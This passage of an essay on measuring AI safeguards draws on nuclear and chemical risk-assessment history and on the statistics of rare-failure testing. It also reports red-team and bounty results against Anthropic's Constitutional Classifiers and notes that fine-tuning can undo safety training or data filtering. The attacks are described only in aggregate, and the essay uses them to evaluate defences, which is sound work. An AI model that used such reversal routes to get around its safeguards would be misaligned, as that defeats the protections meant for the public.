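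One of several experiments proposed at the workshop was to check whether software built to a standard's stricter levels contains fewer dangerous faults than software built to its more lenient ones. Another is to plant defects in a program and count how many inspectors find under different inspection procedures. Good safety-critical software is not expected to fail, so there are almost no failures to count. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) therefore propose testing the reasoning instead, by checking a theory that turns assessors' confidence that a program has no faults into a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failing.

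Researchers can also test a condition that a standard needs to work. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, sketched studies of whether less prescriptive standards require more competent regulators. This matters for safety cases because Wilkinson's defence of them relies on regulators who can find the faults in an argument. If regulators lacked this skill, that would be serious evidence against safety cases. If they had it, safety cases could still fail for other reasons, so this kind of experiment cannot prove that a standard is good.

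Planting defects seems the easiest of these ideas to apply to AI. A company could write 100 mock applications to release a model, each with one serious flaw, and have its review board check a random 50 before all 100 go to the managers who make the final decision. If the managers catch 20 of the 50 flaws without the board's help and 35 of 50 with it, the board stops half of the flaws that would otherwise get through. This would be far better evidence than most boards have. But the result would overstate the board's value if planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones, and the company would still have to estimate how much harm each flaw might cause.

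### One at a time, or all together

Product safeguards are easier to test, and developers have begun to agree on how to test them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that helped fund the laboratory trial, describes its members' practice in a report on safeguards for severe risks. The report covers the model and the system around it but not governance or safety culture, so it does not address review boards.

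The Forum lists several possible testing methods, including internal safety teams, outside red teams, access for independent researchers, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. It does not recommend one test in particular.

Developers test safeguards both separately and in combination. Separate tests locate a weakness precisely and can happen before the rest of the system is ready. Combined tests better reflect real use and can reveal problems that arise only when parts that work well alone are combined.

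Neither kind of test measures the marginal risk reduction from one safeguard. To measure that, the company has to test the whole system again without that safeguard. For six safeguards, it would test the complete system and six versions that each lack a different safeguard. This takes fairly little effort with automated attacks, but much more with human red-teamers, who need time to look for weaknesses in each version.

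A cheaper method uses the company's own records. Suppose a filter blocked 1,000 dangerous requests last month. Engineers could send the same requests to a sealed copy of the system with that filter switched off. If the other safeguards stopped 960 of them, only the filter would have stopped the remaining 40. The true figure may be higher, because people would probably try more often if they found the filter gone.

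All of these tests count requests or successful attacks, not harm. The Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways to turn such results into estimates of residual risk. These estimates have to account for each safeguard, how the safeguards work together, and how well the company protects the model from theft.

### How the effect changes after release

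A safeguard's measured effect can go out of date quickly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that retraining a model on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo its safety training, and that users can often restore "unlearned" knowledge with a small set of data. Filtering the training data can also be reversed. The developers of Evo, an AI model for biological design, left harmful viral data out of its training, but CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users added such data back by training the released model further.

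A developer's ability to fix a safeguard depends on how it released the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair a filter the day after someone publishes a way around it, so the safeguard may improve over time. Moonshot has much less control over copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

The effect can also change while the safeguard stays the same. Hong and colleagues expect novices to get better at getting help from AI models as they become more familiar with the models, which would increase the uplift that a good filter prevents. The filter prevents less uplift when another company releases an equally capable model without one.

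To measure the lasting effect of Moonshot's data removal, someone could retrain both versions of the model on the same publicly available security material and test them again. If the scores were then 92% and 90%, say, a determined attacker could undo most of the removal's effect for little more than the price of the retraining. If most of the 9.5-point gap remained, Moonshot would have good evidence that leaving material out of the training data protects a model even after its developer has lost control of it.

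## How far can risk estimates be trusted?

Most estimates of AI risk go well beyond what anyone has measured. Analysts can test a filter, but they have to guess how many people will attack it and what the attackers would achieve. Nuclear and chemical engineers have combined measurements with guesses like this for decades, and others have checked some of their results.

### The Reactor Safety Study

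American officials wanted probabilities for reactor accidents long before anyone could supply them. *WASH-1400*, an NRC history (Bartel, 2016), describes how some experts refused to give a figure for the government's 1957 study of reactor accidents because doing so would suggest that such an estimate was possible. For an update in 1965, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials did not believe this result, which they blamed on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, and they never published the update.

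In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update. The Atomic Energy Commission refused, but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led the work, which took about 60 people three years and cost about \$4 million. Basing their analysis on two plants, they used fault trees and event trees to trace thousands of possible accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

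Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors running, that is a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. It estimated that an accident at one of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, and it gave the same figure for a meteor. The team thought its nuclear probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

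That range drew some of the most serious criticism. In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the stated error ranges were in general "greatly understated". The data were often sparse, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were questionable. The reviewers also found the assumptions about evacuation too optimistic and the treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error inadequate.

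They were harsher about the executive summary, which most people read instead of the full report. Lewis told the commission that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, not a summary of the report. In a January 1979 policy statement, the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation where the data and techniques were good enough.

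It is hard to say how much damage the total had done. NRC staff found in their records only a few licensing matters in which the study had played a substantive part, three of which needed another look. But they admitted in their memo that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainties. In 1974 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, Dixy Lee Ray, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Anyone can calculate poker odds exactly, so the comparison made the reactor estimate seem more precise than it was.

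### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and part of the core melted. Engineers had previously worried most about a large pipe breaking suddenly, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks like this one mattered more. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying key weaknesses behind the accident, and says this restored the study's credibility.

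That verdict is somewhat generous. The team identified the right kind of accident but not the actual sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. Three Mile Island also had a different design from the plants in the study. Human error has remained a weak point in risk estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that nuclear risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

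The accident made meltdown rates above the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year more plausible, though one accident cannot settle the true rate. American reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years when the study came out, and perhaps 400 by March 1979. The chance of at least one meltdown in 400 reactor-years is 2% at the central estimate, about 10% at the top of the study's stated range (1 in 4,000), and 33% at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

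Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, judged the study more favorably almost forty years later, calling its frequencies "more or less right". An NRC study of five plants in 1990, which drew on 15 more years of data and research, got similar results and found the plants somewhat safer. That agreement is encouraging, but the 1990 analysts used much the same method, so they could have repeated some of the same mistakes.

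### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Measuring how much a risk estimate depends on who makes it requires several teams to analyse the same thing. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes such a comparison, which the European Union's ASSURANCE project ran between 1998 and 2001. Seven experienced teams studied a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, in one large refrigerated tank and ten pressurised ones. Ships, trucks and a pipeline supplied the plant.

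Six of the teams estimated how often the same 11 accidents would happen. Their first estimates differed widely. For a break in the connection between a truck and the arm that unloads it, they ranged from once in 270 years to once in almost 7 million years.

Many of the reasons were mundane. The teams had assumed different lengths for the same pipe, and some had ignored that a pipe was in use for only part of the year. Only some counted valves and flanges. They took failure rates from different databases, or picked different rates from the same one. The project therefore set common values for several of these assumptions, such as the length of pipe and the number of deliveries, and asked the teams to calculate again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

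| Accident | First estimates | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The connection to a ship breaks | 1,400 | 620 |
| The connection to a truck breaks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, almost all of the disagreement was about facts that the plant's staff could have supplied. For the truck connection, much of it came from one team, which had divided the accident into four possible causes, found failure data for only one and guessed the rest. Those guesses largely determined its estimate. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest. For the truck's tank, the spread grew because one team's new figure was more than 600 times its old one.

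Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly a factor of 10 to 100. It was in that range for six of the 11 accidents, smaller for the 10-inch pipe and larger for the other four. They also mention an earlier exercise in which each team's error range for its own result was much narrower than the spread between teams. The Lewis group had also complained that Rasmussen's error range, a factor of five, was too narrow. An analyst's error range usually covers doubts about the inputs, but not the chance that another competent analyst would have set up the problem differently.

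The teams also disagreed about consequences. For a pressurised tank that burst in calm weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams meant different things by "catastrophic rupture". Some assumed the whole tank vanished at once, while others assumed the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid.

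Some of the results that planners would use varied much less. A planner might forbid new housing wherever the yearly risk of death is above one in a million. The five teams with comparable results put the edge of that zone between 820 and 1,676 metres away on average, which is about a factor of two apart. That is a serious disagreement for anyone who owns land in between, but far smaller than the one about how often a truck's connection would break.

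### Rankings and counting barriers

The six teams agreed better about which accidents were most likely. In the first round, four of them ranked the ship connection first. When they recalculated with shared assumptions, all six did, although their estimates for it still differed by a factor of about 600. They agreed less consistently about the least likely accidents. All six initially placed the truck's tank among them, but only four ranked it last after the recalculation.

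The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, rather than estimating frequencies. A developer might count layers of safeguards in the same way. The team ranked a break in the ship connection among the least likely accidents because it required four or more failures, and an accident with the truck's tank among the most likely because it required only one or two. This nearly reversed the other teams' ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers does not measure how good each one is.

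A single exercise cannot prove that the six teams were right. They shared some data sources and may have made the same mistakes. But the result weakens the case for counting layers as a safe way to avoid dubious numbers, because the count was also an estimate of likelihood, and it treated a weak barrier as equal to a strong one.

### Fifteen analyses of fuel tanks

In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. Operators of similar sites then used layer of protection analysis to decide whether they needed better protection against overfilling. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these analyses, seven in detail, for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

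With existing protection in place, the estimated frequency of the harm, usually a death, ranged from about once in 50 million years to about once in 500 years. This range leaves out one entry that shows a higher risk with protection than without it, presumably by mistake. The sites had different equipment and deliveries, so some of the spread was real. The reviewers could not separate these real differences from the effects of the analysts' choices, but they found many errors.

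The most common mistake was to copy failure rates from a general standard without showing that they suited the site. Many analysts also failed to show that their layers were independent. One company counted the failure of its automatic tank gauge as a possible cause of an overflow, then counted an alarm as protection even though it relied on the same gauge and would fail with it. The same company claimed that staff training cut the risk to a fifth and that its fire alarm and emergency procedures halved it again. Together these claims cut the estimated risk to a tenth, although the method's rules allow neither of them.

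Human error dominated several of the figures in every analysis, and often nobody had justified the error rate. Only one of the 15 teams had checked how much its conclusion would change if an input was wrong. Chambers and colleagues warn that the method looks easier than it is.

Still, 11 of the 15 analyses recommended a new or better overfill protection system, which the reviewers thought was a good position, given the problems. For the company with the double-counted gauge, they thought some inputs were too low and others too cautious, but agreed that the proposed shutdown system was reasonable. A poor estimate can support a sound decision if a wide range of estimates would lead to the same decision. The three analyses that concluded existing protection was enough are more worrying, because an error there could leave a site without equipment it needs.

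### What testing cannot establish

One might hope to avoid all this by testing the complete system until its failure rate is clear. For rare failures this soon becomes impossible. Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need a clean run long enough that a system with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

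$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If the testers see a single failure, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/p, where p is the target failure rate, even if they have good reason to call the failure a fluke.

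Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one dangerous failure in a billion flight hours would require 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies day and night would still take 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also considered models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and found that these still require too much testing.

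Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their conclusion alongside an international standard that describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

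A Bayesian calculation shows how little a clean record proves by itself. Suppose that an analyst begins with no idea of a system's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is:

$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the unknown failure rate, and the first part of the integral is the analyst's belief about it after the period without failure. A year without failure therefore justifies only a 50% probability that the next year will also be free of failure. To justify a higher probability, the analyst needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the design or records from similar systems.

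Rasmussen's team was in this position. From 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Its estimate was 300 times lower, based on failure records for pumps and valves and on assumptions about how these parts fail together. Fault trees let analysts estimate rates too low to test directly, but the estimates are no more reliable than those assumptions.

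### When the system and the attacker change

AI developers can run trials more cheaply than aircraft makers can. If an automated test costs one cent, 3 million cost \$30,000, so a company could plausibly show that fewer than one in a million requests of a certain kind get a harmful answer. But the formula assumes that each trial is independent, that testers recognise every failure and that the trials resemble real use.

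Test requests are often rewordings of one another. If a company tests 3,000 rewordings of 30 basic requests, and the model treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the company has effectively run 30 trials. Finding no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support. If the software that grades the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the company needs twice as many trials to support the same limit.

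The clean record also applies only to the version that the company tested. A retrained model may fail on requests that the old one refused, whereas a pump of the same make will probably fail about as often next year. The hypothetical company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its defences every 24 hours. To have the same evidence for each version, it would have to repeat its 3 million trials every day. In practice it would assume that most updates change little, which is reasonable, but the trials have not shown this.

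Attackers make the risk estimate even less reliable, because they look for the rare request that defeats every safeguard. If one ordinary request in 10 million does so, a test of 3 million ordinary requests has a 74% chance of missing them all. More trials of the same kind would help only if they happened to include such a request, so the company also needs people or programs that search for one.

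### Are doubtful numbers better than none?

People who defend risk estimates usually argue that an estimate with explicit assumptions can be audited, and seldom claim that the totals are accurate. Past cases support this argument well. The Lewis group could say which parts of the reactor study were weak, and the NRC then funded research on earthquakes, fires and human error. The ASSURANCE teams found that a 20,000-fold disagreement about a pipe came largely from how they had treated its length and use. Chambers and colleagues could point to the alarm that depended on a broken gauge.

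However, a numerical estimate can be audited only if there is a full record and somebody with the time and standing to read it. The Lewis group complained that the reactor study was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning, and that the study team had ignored or evaded some good criticism. Many of the fuel tank analyses lacked the documents needed to check them. The NRC also took more than three years to withdraw its support for the reactor study's summary, and appointed the reviewers only after pressure from Congress.

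Defenders also say that a ranking of accidents can be right even when the estimates behind it are wrong. If every estimate is ten times too low, the order stays the same. The evidence for this is fairly good for the highest-ranked accidents. The ammonia teams agreed on the most likely one, and Rasmussen's team was right to stress small leaks. That team also highlighted the total loss of electrical power at a plant, although the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. But a ranking covers only the accidents that analysts list, and errors in the estimates are seldom the same size for every accident.

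This defence also removes much of the reason for estimating risk in numbers. A developer can use a ranking to decide which safeguard to improve first, but deciding when there are enough safeguards requires an absolute figure to compare with a limit. Even the NRC's thresholds for changes to a plant are absolute amounts of added risk, so if an analysis produces estimates that are all ten times too low, the risk added by a change will look ten times smaller than it is.

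The third defence is that people who refuse to estimate a risk still make a judgement about it, but leave it unstated. Before 1975, American nuclear regulators required designers to plan for "credible" accidents and ignore the rest. Planning for a loss of power but not a meteor strike was a judgement about probability, even though nobody put a figure on it. When Rasmussen's team calculated the risks, meltdowns turned out to be more likely than experts had expected, and most of them less harmful. These apparent errors in the old judgements would have been hard to find while the judgements were unstated.

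This seems right, but it does not show that the explicit number will be better than the hidden one. People may also accept a number when they would have questioned a vague judgement, as happened with the reactor summary. The record best supports publishing the estimate with a range wide enough to include what other competent analysts would have said, and not comparing it with poker odds.

### How the AI estimates compare

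The SaferAI team's cybercrime models are explicit about each step of an attack, and the team warns against using the exact figures for decisions, which is more than the reactor summary did. Their weakest point is probably that eight of the nine use one language model to play five experts. The five answers may share that model's mistakes, so close agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right. The ammonia exercise suggests that the real uncertainty is wider than any single team's range.

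The disagreement about AI risk is large but not absurd compared with that about chemical plants. In the one cybercrime model that both humans and the language model estimated, their figures for the increase in damage sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The forecasts of a human-caused epidemic that Parry and colleagues collected varied more, with even the middle half spanning a factor of 200. For most of the ammonia accidents, the whole group's estimates were within a factor of 100 once the group shared its assumptions.

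Most of the likelihood bands in the risk levels that Wisakanto and colleagues propose span a factor of ten. Two competent teams whose likelihood estimates differ by a factor of 100 could therefore place the same scenario about two levels apart on the ten-level scale. Anyone who sets a rule that starts at level 6 should expect arguments about scenarios at levels 4 to 8.

Nobody seems to have tested whether different analysts would produce the same AI risk rankings. A version of the ammonia exercise would be fairly easy to arrange. Several teams could receive the same chatbot, test results and list of safeguards, and each would say which safeguard to strengthen first. If most of them chose the same one, a developer could act on that answer without trusting any team's estimate of the total risk.

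Cybercrime estimates should also improve faster than nuclear ones did, because attacks happen every day and analysts can compare predictions with reported losses, though those reports are incomplete. Analysts will have almost no such data for correcting estimates of biological catastrophe. They can check some of the inputs, such as how many novices complete a laboratory task, but not the final figure.

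A developer can still use a rough total if it is far from the limit. In the invented misuse example, the assistant added an estimated 0.125 successful attacks a year, and one possible limit was 0.1. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from 0.0125 to 1.25, so it could be above or below the limit. If the estimate were 0.001, the same error would put the true figure at 0.01 at most, still well below the limit.

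## What unmeasured layers cost

A developer that cannot determine its total risk may keep every safeguard as a precaution, and so keep paying for the useless ones.

Some of these drawbacks grow with use. A filter needs computing power for every conversation it reads, sometimes blocks harmless questions, and can slow the system down. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so that users don't have to wait for a check at the end.

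Safeguards also cost money before release. The same paper lists about forty authors, so staff time was probably a large part of the expense. A late release reduces sales, and the people who build one safeguard can't spend that time on another. This lost safety work is the easiest to overlook because it isn't recorded as an expense.

Computing and refusals are the easiest burdens to quantify. The Frontier Model Forum says safeguards vary significantly in the time and resources they need, but its report does not cover review boards. The Nimrod's safety case, which cost more than £400,000, is one of the few process safeguards with a published price.

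### A filter with a known price

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers is a rare case of a developer publishing both a safeguard's effects and its drawbacks. The classifiers are filters around a model. To build them, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, uses a language model to generate examples of each, and trains the filters on those examples.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to \$15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much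 for a commercial product.

The researchers then built a version that used less computing power and refused less often, aimed it at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that this rise was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

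The best results from the two halves of this study come from different systems, though they are easy to combine by mistake. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the modest overhead is that of its successor.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later versions by having people attack each one. They counted a weakness as serious if exploiting it produced useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

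| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small filter, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

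The probe in the last version is a simple calculation on internal activity that the model produces anyway, so it adds almost no computing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar result, in which pairing a probe with a larger filter kept most of the filter's performance and took little more computing than the probe alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for one of the company's models.

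Suppose a company spends \$100 million a year on running a model, and a filter would prevent \$10 million of harm. At 23.7% extra computing, the filter would cost \$23.7 million, more than twice what it saves, but at 1% it would cost \$1 million, a tenth of what it saves. A developer who rejected the filter in 2025 because of its price should therefore have reconsidered it a year later.

The improvement in safety is less certain than the saving. The second version's rate of serious weaknesses was less than half the first's, but if the two were equally strong, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. For the last version, the figure is about 15%. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between rounds. No tester in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the third version, but outside experts did, with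 a lot of effort and automated tools.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own copy of the older design, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect of adding their safeguards one at a time, which few developers publish. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time. The figure is this low probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions. Safety training reduced it to 14%, then a filter on questions reduced it to 2% and a filter on answers to 0.5%. If the two filters cost the same to run, the second cost eight times as much for each harmful answer it stopped. But the researchers report only one order. If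 they had added the filter on answers first, it might have had the lower cost per harmful answer stopped.

### Two prices for one safeguard

The order in which safeguards are added has the same effect on cost in the invented example from the first section, where A, B and C together stopped 990 of 1,000 attempts. Suppose each safeguard costs \$1 million a year and every attempt it stops would have caused one harm.

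| Safeguard | Cost per harm avoided if it stands alone | Cost per harm avoided if added last |
|---|---|---|
| A | \$1,111 | \$11,111 |
| B | \$2,000 | \$100,000 |
| C | \$1,250 | \$25,000 |

B costs the company \$1 million whether or not A and C are in place. It stops 500 attempts by itself but only 10 more when A and C are already there, so the cost per harm avoided rises from \$2,000 to \$100,000. If the company has tested B only in isolation, it will believe it is paying \$2,000.

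The average cost per attempt stopped doesn't show this either. The three safeguards cost \$3 million and stop 990 attempts, or about \$3,000 per attempt, which makes the whole set look like good value. Dividing B's cost by its Shapley value gives about \$5,100 per attempt, but that is also not the cost per extra attempt stopped by keeping B.

Whether \$100,000 is too much to prevent one harm depends on how bad the harm is. If each harm does \$50,000 of damage, B costs \$1 million a year to prevent \$500,000 of damage. If each harm kills somebody, B is cheap. The company should also compare B with other uses of the money. If another \$1 million project would prevent 50 equally bad harms, choosing B instead lets 40 more of them happen.

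B can still be worth its cost as a backup. When A is broken, B stops 100 attempts a year instead of 10. At \$50,000 per harm, B pays for itself if it stops an average of 20 a year, which would require A to be broken about 11% of the time. A company that tests A monthly and repairs it quickly will keep its downtime far below that.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law deals with this kind of trade-off by requiring employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to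 the risk it would remove.

This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which a company would reject any measure that cost more than it saved. *ALARP*, a journal paper on the principle, notes that some regulators require improvements whose costs substantially exceed their benefits. No court has set how far costs may exceed benefits. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, a former head of HSE suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is high.

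HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Using official values from 2003 for deaths and injuries, HSE multiplies the harm by its probability over the 25 years the plant will run and finds that eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. With a factor of ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

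In that example the measure removes the whole risk, so its benefit is easy to define. With several layers, the test works only if the company knows roughly what the new layer adds. HSE tells its inspectors to judge each measure against the present situation, including the safeguards already in place. Australia's rail regulator, ONRSR, applies the same test and is more explicit. Its *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) asks for at least two estimates of risk, one before the new measure and one after.

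At \$50,000 per harm, the stand-alone figures for safeguard B give a benefit of \$25 million for a cost of \$1 million, which clearly justifies installing it. With A and C already in place, B's benefit is \$500,000, half its cost. B is then exactly at the limit if the allowed factor is two, and the company must install it if the factor is ten.

Under the rule, HSE also counts installation, training, maintenance and lost production only when the company itself bears the cost. An AI company could therefore count the customers it loses through false refusals, but not the time lost by a chemist whose question is wrongly refused. HSE ignores whether a company can afford a measure. For delays, it distinguishes between lost and postponed income. An oil field that closes for a month still has its oil afterwards, so the operator can claim little more than interest on the delayed income. An AI company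 would have a better case for claiming lost sales, because a model released a month late has a month less to sell before newer models overtake it.

### The case against measuring everything

British practice partly supports people who would rather not put a figure on each layer. ONR calls the test "primarily a qualitative one". A company has to explain what more it could do and why it should not do it, and most cases need no cost-benefit analysis. HSE accepts a simple comparison of costs and benefits for many decisions. Where an industry has well-established good practice, a company can usually follow it without calculating anything.

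Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, goes further and argues that the law does not require anyone to quantify risk and that estimates for rare accidents are guesswork. Miller gives the example of an extra brake light in a car's rear window. There are sensible reasons to fit one, but any figure for the lives it saves is invented until researchers have plenty of data on cars with and without it. Drivers might even follow more closely because they could see further ahead, and so cancel the benefit.

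This is a strong objection to precise totals, and the ammonia exercise supports it, but it is a weaker objection to a rough estimate of what one layer adds. Miller wants companies to make a well-reasoned argument instead of a calculation, but an argument that a filter costs too much for what it does has to include some idea of what it does. This can be as simple as evidence that the other layers already stop nearly everything the filter catches. Good practice also gives AI developers less guidance than it gives factory owners. ONR finds it less helpful in novel situations, and HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough.

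Measurement also costs money. Sharma and colleagues paid their testers \$95,000, or about \$20 per estimated hour, not counting the researchers' own salaries. A company would be foolish to spend that much to decide whether to keep a \$5,000 warning system. If it delays a cheap safeguard until the study is complete, users go without that protection.

The most worrying objection is that a cost-effectiveness rule gives managers a respectable reason to remove protection. They know the computing bill to the dollar but have only a doubtful estimate of the harm prevented, and their company produces both figures. British regulators try to prevent abuse by checking for inflated costs and understated benefits. They do not let companies use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to depart from good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective.

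Regulators are stricter still about removing safeguards. HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for major hazard inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, said that relaxing controls would be exceptional. ONRSR lets a company remove a control in a few cases, including when newer measures have reduced what it contributes, but the company must assess the risk first. The company may not remove a control just to save money. It also may not move resources from a smaller risk to a larger one if this leaves the smaller risk higher than is reasonably practicable, even though the move might save more lives overall.

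These rules reduce the danger, but they depend on a regulator who can enforce them. An AI company that applies a cost-effectiveness test to itself has no such regulator. However, refusing to measure a safeguard does little to protect it from budget cuts. A manager looking for savings will see its exact cost and no known benefit, and can't tell whether it does a lot of good or none.

### When a measurement is worth buying

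A measurement is worth making when its result could change a decision and the expected improvement in that decision outweighs the resources the measurement requires. Decision analysts call this expected improvement the value of information.

Suppose the company is unsure about safeguard B because it does not know whether A and C fail independently. If they do, 20 attempts a year get past both, and B stops 10 of them. If every attempt that A misses also gets past C, 100 get past both, and B stops 50. The company thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Each harm costs \$50,000, so B prevents either \$500,000 or \$2.5 million of damage a year, and it costs \$1 million.

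Without a study, the company should keep B, because the average benefit is \$1.5 million and the expected gain is \$500,000. With a perfect study, it would keep B only if B stops 50 attempts, and otherwise save the money:

$$0.5 \times \$1.5\text{ million} + 0.5 \times \$0 = \$750{,}000$$

The study therefore improves the expected result by \$250,000 a year, and the company should pay no more than that for each year the answer remains valid. An imperfect study is worth less. If the company replaces its model every three months and must repeat the study each time, even a perfect study is worth only about \$62,500, which is less than Sharma and colleagues paid their testers.

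If B cost \$100,000 a year instead of \$1 million, the company would keep it whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision. The same is true if each harm does enough damage. At \$1 million per harm, for example, B prevents at least \$10 million of damage.

A rule that favours safety also reduces the need for precise figures. If the company must keep B unless it costs more than ten times its benefit, it can drop B only if B stops fewer than two attempts a year. Both of its estimates are well above that. HSE's checklist treats uncertain inputs similarly. If a figure could be wrong by a factor of three, and the cost exceeds the allowed limit by a smaller factor, the analysis is not a compelling reason to leave the safeguard out. The company can then install the safeguard, or pay for a better estimate if the safeguard is expensive enough to justify it.

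Measurements can help a developer decide how to build a safeguard as well as whether to keep it. Anthropic found that the prototype classifiers refused 44% of traffic, which ruled out releasing them as they were. Later comparisons showed that it could cut most of the computing cost with no increase in the weaknesses found. A company that has several filters but no such figures can start cheaply by replaying its own blocked requests, and pay for human testers only if the results leave an expensive decision open.

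## Why the same safety requirement is read in different ways

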